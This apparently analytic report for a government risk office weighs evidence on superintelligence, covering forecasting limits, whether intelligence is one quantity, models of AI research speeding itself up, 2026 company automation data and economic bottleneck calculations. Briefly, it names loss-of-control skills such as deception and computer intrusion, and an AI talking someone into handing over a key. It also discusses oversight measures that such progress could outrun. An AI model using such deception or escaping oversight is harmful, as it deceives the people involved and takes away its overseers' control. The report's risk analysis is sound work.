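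The most useful numbers come from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the score is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

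At the end of the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37 (lower is better). People would get roughly these scores if they always assigned the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to a probability of about 81%, although different questions may explain part of that improvement. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, which suggests that better reasoning about public information can improve forecasts considerably.

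The contest also gives some evidence about cooperation. Forecasters in teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala thinks AI could gain more from teamwork, because human team members each had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. That is plausible, but the human teams probably gained partly because their members made different mistakes, and copies of one AI might make the same ones.

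Sotala gives several reasons to expect room above the human level:

- According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables.
- The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals all limit human brains. None of these has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be.
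- The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability doesn't always need an enormous increase in hardware.
- Differences in ability continue to matter even among very able people. In a long-running US study of gifted youth, 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the top 1% went on to earn patents, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter. Among those who ranked about one in 10,000, the figure was 19%.

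The biological constraints are the best evidence on this list. The birth canal and the brain's energy supply limited how far human intelligence could evolve, and it would be a strange coincidence if useful intelligence had exactly the same limit. But we can't tell from this how much further the limit is. The patent figures are weaker evidence because they cover only the human range, and because gifted children may also get better teaching and contacts. They do count against the idea that extra ability stops being useful just below genius.

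Sotala became less confident between versions of the paper. In a draft, Sotala (2016) wrote that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice, and that AI systems could plausibly become dominant actors within days or weeks. After review, the abstract claimed only that AI "could still substantially improve on human intelligence". The revised paper still describes a rapid rise as impossible to rule out. The risk office should use the later version and treat "days or weeks" as a scenario that the evidence on expertise neither supports nor excludes.

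### Where chaos and missing data set limits

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that uncertainty eventually overwhelms any forecast, however much computing power the forecaster has. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in today's measurements grow until the prediction is useless. If the error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, and reducing it a thousandfold (about ten halvings) extends it by only about twenty. A superintelligence might analyse the existing measurements better than people do, but it couldn't recover a temperature that nobody measured.

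Politics may be even harder to predict. Sotala cites evidence that people can predict events up to a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, while forecasts three to five years ahead are little better than chance. He also borrows a thought experiment from Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can know how.

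Some things that people can't predict now may still be predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere. By 2015, fairly simple programs could judge someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than the person's friends. A system that couldn't foresee a rare event might still predict how people would respond to it. Superforecasters showed no ability to predict events like the September 11 attacks, but Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner think these forecasters could have predicted whether the United States would then threaten the Taliban.

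Fields also differ in how much a system needs to interact with the world to learn them. Chess players learn from published games by guessing each move before looking it up. The Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. Sotala expected AI to be able to master mathematics and software security largely in this way, whereas physics would probably need new experiments. Later results supported this expectation. In 2026, AI runs found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel. An internal OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Both results are poor evidence about fields where an answer takes years to check.

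### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that a single scale runs from animals through people to superintelligence. He argued this in a 2026 open letter to Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He accuses people who predict doom of extending the scale to "perfect omniscience". According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

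The disagreement is several years old. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email exchange about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities.

The AI researcher François Chollet distrusts high scores for a different reason. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" because, as Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* explains, training and prior knowledge can hide how badly a system copes with anything new. Suppose two programs win 90% of their games, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Sotala's definition also rewards learning from few observations. If Chollet is right, superintelligence is still possible, but high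 scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence for it.

Another essay from the same newsletter, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues against the idea that intelligence comes in equal steps. It quotes Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which would mean that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But "the same amount" means nothing without a unit. Similarly, knowing the order in which runners finished a race doesn't tell us how far ahead the winner was.

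Alexander replied to Pinker in autumn 2026 that he doesn't need a precise scale of intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later versions will keep improving and at some point exceed people. Critics once pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more, he notes, but GPT-4 could. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so at the present level or just below the human one.

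He also defends the idea of general ability with data. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have reported similar patterns within rats and primates and between species. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He responds to the objection that AI is good at some things and bad at others by arguing that steady improvement would eventually bring even its worst skills above the human level.

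*On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) is a parody that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a person, because size has no single meaning. A snake is long but low, and a bubble has a wide surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. The parody is a good reply to Pinker and anyone else who thinks superintelligence is a meaningless idea.

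It doesn't show that AI will become superintelligent, though. A cruise ship is bigger than a person by every reasonable measure of size, but different measures of AI ability still give different answers about whether AI exceeds people. The 80% figure doesn't resolve this, because it describes how models compare with one another, not with people. Suppose that on a scale where a human expert scores 100, successive models rise from 50 to 500 at mathematics and from 5 to 50 at judging what a client really wants. If the two scores rise in exact proportion, a single factor would explain all the variation, but the best model would still score only half as high as the expert on the second skill.

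For the weak skills to catch up, as Alexander expects, they must also keep improving. A skill might stop improving early because useful feedback is scarce, and Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies most strongly to such skills. Research taste may be an early example, since newer models scored worse than older ones on Anthropic's test of it.

Alexander's case that machines can be more intelligent than people in a meaningful sense is stronger than Pinker's case against it. Pinker is right that greater intelligence alone doesn't make a machine good at everything. The risk office also needs to know how far AI might exceed people and in which fields, but Alexander's reasoning only supports ranking the two by intelligence.

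### Which claims survive if ability stays uneven

If AI becomes far better than people in many fields but remains worse in some, certain versions of the claim that superintelligence deserves priority will hold up better than others.

| Version of the claim | What it requires | If ability stays uneven |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people at everything | No weak fields | Fails |
| AI will do whole jobs without people | Competence at every step | Fails for any job with a weak step |
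| AI will transform certain fields | Strength in those fields and a way to check the results | Survives for those fields |
| AI could help someone do exceptional harm | Strength in a few dangerous skills | Survives |
| People could lose control of AI | Skills such as planning, deception and breaking into computers | Depends on which skills are weak |

A system's weak skills matter most when it has to do a whole job alone. If a job has ten independent steps, and a system gets each of the first nine right 99.9% of the time but the last only 60% of the time, it will finish the whole job correctly about 59% of the time. Making the first nine steps perfect would raise that only to 60%. An employer would do better to leave the last step to a person.

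Someone who wants to cause harm with an uneven AI system can choose a task that suits its strengths. A system that gives poor career advice may still help a criminal break into a bank's computers. People can also make up for its weaknesses. A company or an army that supplied the missing judgement could achieve much of what a true superintelligence would, so a system's unevenness is less reassuring when capable people work with it.

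If AI's abilities stay uneven, the risk office should give less weight to arguments that depend on AI running a whole economy or research programme on its own. Arguments about particular dangerous skills remain as strong, but they belong in the register's entry for general systems short of superintelligence.

### "Far above experts" does not mean "able to do anything"

People discussing superintelligence often assume that a system far better than humans at a task would have no limits at that task. For example, an analyst might note that a system would be far better than any expert at breaking into computers, and then assume that no computer could keep it out.

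Greater intelligence wouldn't help a system guess a random encryption key any faster. A file encrypted with a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. If a superintelligence had all the computing power from the copies calculation and could test one key with each operation, which is far too generous, it would test 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> keys a second. Searching half of the keys would still take about 10<sup>57</sup> seconds, more than 10<sup>39</sup> times the present age of the universe.

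Instead of guessing the key, the AI could look for a mistake in the encryption software or persuade someone who has the key to hand it over. An analyst who concluded from the arithmetic that the file was safe would be making the opposite error, because the arithmetic rules out only guessing. To judge the danger, the office has to list the routes to a harmful result and find what limits each one, such as computing power, missing information, the time an experiment takes or a person's consent.

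Sotala makes a similar point about plans. An AI could beat human opponents by learning and adapting faster than they do, even though he thinks it is "surely impossible" for it to make a single plan that allows for every possibility, as fictional masterminds do. Chess masters beat novices by responding better to each new position, without working out the whole game before their first move.

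## Judging whether AI research would speed itself up

The limits described so far apply to a system whose ability stays fixed. A system that does AI research could raise its own ability, and so perform better in law, medicine, engineering and every other field. A chess program can't do this, because its improvements affect only chess. Much of the case for priority depends on whether AI research would set off Good's intelligence explosion. If it did, expert-level systems might become superintelligent within a year or two, which would leave little time to prepare and might put one developer far ahead of its rivals.

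But a system that is neither superintelligent nor general could start the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research. A system that excelled at AI research and little else could therefore begin an acceleration, and the risk office would have to list it under narrower AI. The acceleration might also stay narrow, with rapid gains in mathematics and programming but slow ones in messier work.

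The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is confusing because it has several meanings, which two of the paper's authors discuss in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Some people use it for any feedback from a model to its successors, which AI has had for years. Others reserve it for research that needs no people, or for growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. A company could automate all its research without achieving this acceleration if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI improved.

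### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the process with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Without some limit on how efficient software can get, efficiency would then become infinite after eight months.

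The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expresses this as *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One doubling of quality therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. If AI does the research, its capacity has also doubled since the last round, so the time each doubling takes, relative to the one before, is:

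2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows.

This version assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*, which describes how strongly the pace of research responds to extra researchers. The paper's central assumptions imply a *p* of about 0.3. The table applies both versions to a case in which the first doubling takes one month and *r* never changes.

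| Returns to research | Value of *p* | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| *r* = 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 8.6 months |
| *r* = 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 12.8 months |
| *r* = 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 24.6 months |

With a *p* of 0.3, whether *r* is above or below 1 changes the time for a thousandfold improvement in software (about ten doublings) only from about nine months to thirteen. Over a period that short, the initial speed matters more, although discussions of the explosion concentrate on *r*. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software now doubles about every three months and that full automation would make progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about eleven days.

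In their model, *r* falls to zero as software approaches its limits, because software can't improve forever on the same hardware. They place those limits between six and sixteen tenfold improvements away. They estimate about a 60% chance that the process would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten. These odds apply only if AI has already replaced every human researcher at a developer and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

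Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* starts from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They double this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then reduce it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen as a field matures. Most of these adjustments are matters of judgement, and a slightly different choice at almost any step would put the result below 1. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

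### How scarce computing power changes the result

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking but no more chips for experiments. In their formula, better thinking can partly replace experiments, and the 900-fold increase makes progress about 15 times faster. If thinking couldn't replace experiments at all, a company that already used all its chips would gain almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive.

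Researchers could perhaps work around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers interviewed for the forecasting project AI 2027 thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. But if the amount of thinking grew 900-fold on the same chips, there would be a nine-hundredth as many experiments for each unit of thought, which is far outside the range those researchers were asked about.

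Training a leading model also takes months. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the next model could use ten times as much effective computing power and still finish training in a third of the time. Long training runs would therefore probably delay faster AI progress but not prevent it.

A greater difficulty is that some algorithms are useful only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is:

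min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because *T* is still 10. Doubling *T* to 20 as well raises capability to 400. If capability works this way, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new data centres. Past progress does seem to have favoured large-scale training, but that may only be because developers expected more chips every year and looked for algorithms to suit them. If so, a chip shortage would make them look for different algorithms.

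### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that people still decide what needs doing, and that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

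Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures that also measure how much companies use AI but not how much faster their research goes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents, and guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Measure | Reported change | What it leaves open |
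|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Whether more code led to more discoveries |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | About fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026 | Whether staff can judge this accurately |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding agents | A hundredfold in six months | How small the share was at the start |
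| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | What the money achieved |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview | How much the better decisions were worth |

The last row comes closest to measuring research skill. Staff estimates deserve particular caution because a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them slower.

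Faster coding can also shift the delay to other steps. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the project would still take 56% as long as before. Anthropic keeps an index of how far it has automated its AI research, and it has likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration.

METR has tried to measure results directly, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, with most of that spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for gains of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. They started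 from a version that people had already optimised heavily, which made the test hard, but frontier research usually starts from such a position.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Such an agent might bring a burst of gains when a company first uses it and few afterwards. For the acceleration to continue, each new model would have to find improvements that the last one couldn't.

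### A test of whether acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues bring this evidence together in one condition. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimates the third quantity at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

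Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. If staff have become four times as productive since then, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A rise of about tenfold would be needed to reach it.

This result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from an estimate that covers only the first phase of training. The paper also cites a later estimate of a tenfold annual improvement across all software work. Using that figure and keeping the others the same raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it.

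Other corrections would lower the estimate. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it concerns people's own tasks, which are only part of what goes into research. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold as companies put more agents to work, which would reduce the return. The authors' best guess is that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think AI's effect on research is growing. METR's note describes the calculation as very loose and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The risk office should treat "below the threshold" as a provisional estimate for 2026 that may not hold in 2027.

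### Thorstad, Chollet and Hanson

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have offered too little evidence for it. He expects good ideas to become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

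Thorstad's chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Chip research became harder, but its results grew much faster than its workforce. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That may be too high, but *r* would still be above 1 unless the estimate were about seven times too high. If chips had done their own research at that rate, progress would have accelerated. Growing difficulty rules out an explosion only if it grows faster than the supply of research, and the chip example doesn't show that it would.

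His point about slow steps is stronger. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still use half as much as before, and the gains would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and anyone who watched only the first months of one could mistake it for the beginning of an explosion.

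Chollet objected to the idea of a self-improving mind in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and depends on a body, tools and a culture. No individual has designed a mind better than their own, he says, and civilisation makes such advances only over generations. He adds that science already improves itself in a sense, because discoveries lead to better instruments for further discoveries, yet exponential growth in the number of scientists has produced roughly linear progress.

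Yudkowsky replied the same year that a mind doesn't need to suit every conceivable world to outperform people across the world we live in. Past science also lacked the feedback that would matter most, because a better microscope doesn't make scientists more intelligent or more numerous, whereas an improvement in AI can do both for automated researchers. Chollet's emphasis on the environment is more convincing. If progress depends mainly on new data from hospitals, factories or long experiments, automated researchers will have to wait for it as people do.

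The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project might discover a few powerful insights, improve its own system and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements by many organisations, which would buy, sell and copy each other's work. He still thought change could be fast, and suggested in another 2008 article that the world economy might come to double every few weeks or months. They disagreed mainly over whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

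Later events have given some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built leading models by spending enormous sums on chips and data, as Hanson's view would suggest. But a few general training methods have improved many abilities together, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson's reply to the fear of a single winner also becomes weaker if progress accelerates. A six-month lead today amounts to half a year of progress, but if ten years of progress took only one, the same lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. The lead would grow this way unless knowledge also spread between companies faster as research sped up.

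### How much of the priority claim remains if progress is gradual

The five-premise argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it still applies if progress is gradual. Slower progress mainly weakens the claims that there would be no warning and that one developer would take control. It also gives people more chances to find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before building stronger ones.

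Suppose it takes a year to develop and test safeguards for each new generation of AI. If one generation arrives each year, the safeguards can keep up. If three years of progress happen in one, three generations arrive before the first safeguards are ready. Cunningham and colleagues think faster progress would also make it harder for workers to change jobs and for laws and regulators to adapt. These are reasons to start preparing early, but they are weaker if progress is expected to be slower.

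Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year. This is a fizzle by the definition used here, but it would begin with systems that could already do all AI research. An official who heard only that progress was slowing might wrongly conclude that there was plenty of time.

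The pace also affects which precautions would work. OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track computing power works best if better AI needs more chips. If software drove the explosion, capability could rise sharply with the same number of chips, and inspectors who counted chips would miss it. Forethought therefore proposes that companies measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders. Companies could also agree not to let AI speed up progress beyond a set limit, such as five times the recent pace, without stronger security and outside oversight. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

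The risk office can ask for better data before it settles on a value of *r*. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI systems, or how much more research a new model makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues list both among the figures that companies could feasibly publish. These figures would help show whether a one-point gain on the capability index allows closer to 5% or 15% more research, and the office could revise its assumptions about warning time with each new model.

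## Estimating the effects on science and the economy

Even very capable AI changes little until people use it in hospitals, factories and offices. An analyst who has estimated a system's ability still has to work out how much more society would produce or discover with it. Economists usually treat production as a set of tasks and estimate how much total output rises when machines take over some of them.

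The effect of speeding up some tasks depends on how well they can make up for others. If a restaurant's chef starts cooking ten times as fast, it can't serve ten times as many customers, because the waiters and dishwashers are no faster. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is 1 or more, doing enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the others. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, called *weak links* or *bottlenecks*, limit the total.

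### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, which makes them poor substitutes. If *y* is how much of a task the economy performs compared with today, total output is:

1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ *y* across all tasks)

Today every *y* is 1, so output is 1. Now suppose AI makes a share *b* of the tasks unlimited in productivity. For those tasks 1 ÷ *y* falls to zero, while for the others it stays at 1. The average is therefore 1 − *b*, and output rises to:

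1 ÷ (1 − *b*)

This assumes that people who lose their tasks to AI do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1 ÷ (1 − *b*) times as many workers, and output rises to:

1 ÷ (1 − *b*)²

The table also gives results for an elasticity of 0.3, the main assumption of two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output at 0.5, workers stay | Output at 0.5, workers move | Output at 0.3, workers stay | Output at 0.3, workers move |
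|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Over a few months, the "workers stay" columns are more realistic, because an accountant can't become an electrician that quickly. Over decades people retrain and students choose different careers, so output would move towards the higher figures. It would reach them only if people could do the remaining tasks, which few people may do well.

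The calculation also shows why the number of tasks a system covers matters more than its skill at any one of them. Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and workers don't switch tasks. Output rises by 11% if one task becomes a million times more productive, but doubles if all ten become twice as productive. A structure predictor resembles the first case, and a general system that is only moderately better than people resembles the second.

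The last tasks to be automated are worth the most, which is a good reason to give weight to generality. Automating the first 50% of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%, which raises output from 50 times today's level to 100 times. A system that could do everything would therefore be worth far more than one that could do nearly everything.

For the same reason, near-complete automation may disappoint people who expect unlimited wealth. At 99% automation, the gain is enormous but finite, and it happens only once. If output rose a hundredfold over 50 years, the economy would grow by nearly 10% a year during that time. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Most of the gain also arrives late. When AI had taken over half of all tasks, output would only have doubled, and an official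 looking at the figures might wrongly conclude that the technology was overrated.

The calculation's main weakness is its fixed list of tasks. A business that can't speed up a slow step can sometimes reorganise to eliminate it, as video streaming eliminated the rental shop counter. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a tractor, but they leave out entirely new tasks. If AI helped businesses avoid slow steps, the table's figures would be too low.

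### How much of the economy AI would have to cover

Real tasks aren't equally important, so Jones and Tonetti replace the share of tasks with the share of costs. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity in everything software does today would raise output by about 2%.

They then assume that work someone could do remotely with a computer accounts for a third of the economy. Making the supply of this work unlimited would raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 20% at 0.3. These low figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the workforce there, the gain at 0.5 would be 100%. A forecaster who quotes the 50% figure should say what they assume the displaced workers do.

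The choice of elasticity therefore matters a lot, and the evidence for a low one comes from the past. Studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to about 3.0% now, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this fall if the elasticity is below 1, because the things computers can't do become relatively more valuable as computing becomes abundant.

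Historical evidence also supports the emphasis on breadth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though the existing machines would have kept improving. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Halving the rate of automation ChatGPT reported cuts the minimum gap between the annual improvement of machines and that of people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

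### Why economists' forecasts differ so much

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) set out the two possibilities that most later work explores. Bottlenecks may limit the growth that automation brings, but growth could still become explosive if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

An example using some of Jones and Tonetti's round numbers shows how explosive growth could happen. Suppose machines do every task, and an economy has machines worth two and a half years of output. If it invests 20% of its output, it adds 8% to its stock of machines each year. Wear and tear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 3%. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, investing the same 20% adds 16%, and growth rises to 11%. Growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving. This can't happen while people remain essential, because the extra machines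 have too few people to work with.

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. At the other extreme, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects very modest effects over the next ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned some of his data choices and calculated a larger gain.

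| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | The next ten years of AI | Less than 0.1 percentage points added to annual productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | The next ten years of AI, with different data | 0.7 points added to annual productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as they have in US business since 1950 | Income per person 13% above its trend in 2060 |
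| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as quickly as computers have | Growth close to 10% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Near-complete automation | Explosive growth this century about as likely as not |

Most of these forecasts are compatible because they estimate different things. You can get a figure like Acemoglu's by assuming that AI makes a small share of work somewhat cheaper. For example, cutting costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises output by about 1%, or 0.1% a year over a decade. That calculation is almost no use for estimating the effects of a system able to do nearly all tasks. The risk office would make a serious mistake if it used his estimate to judge superintelligence, or used a model of full automation to forecast next year's tax revenue.

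Estimates also differ on how much it matters whether AI can ever do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, whether AI can ever do the last 3% of tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. In their fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't actually be infinite, so that result only marks where the model stops describing an economy. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and treat the two cases as extremes.

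Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the dispute to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, also disputes the timing of automation. Growth reaches at most 13% a year by 2040 in the scenarios the post discusses, but the blogger expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%.

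Erdil and Besiroglu think the bottleneck objection is relatively weak. They argue that even if regulation or a preference for human service protected large parts of the economy, automating the rest would bring massive temporary gains. The table of outputs supports them at an elasticity of 0.5, where automating 90% of tasks raises output at least tenfold. At 0.3, if workers can't move, output rises less than threefold, which would hardly be explosive growth if it took 30 years.

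### The five limits Amodei listed

Scientific research has bottlenecks too. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed to study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he identified:

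- **Slow experiments.** A better scientist can choose more informative experiments and run many at once, but can't make a mouse age faster.
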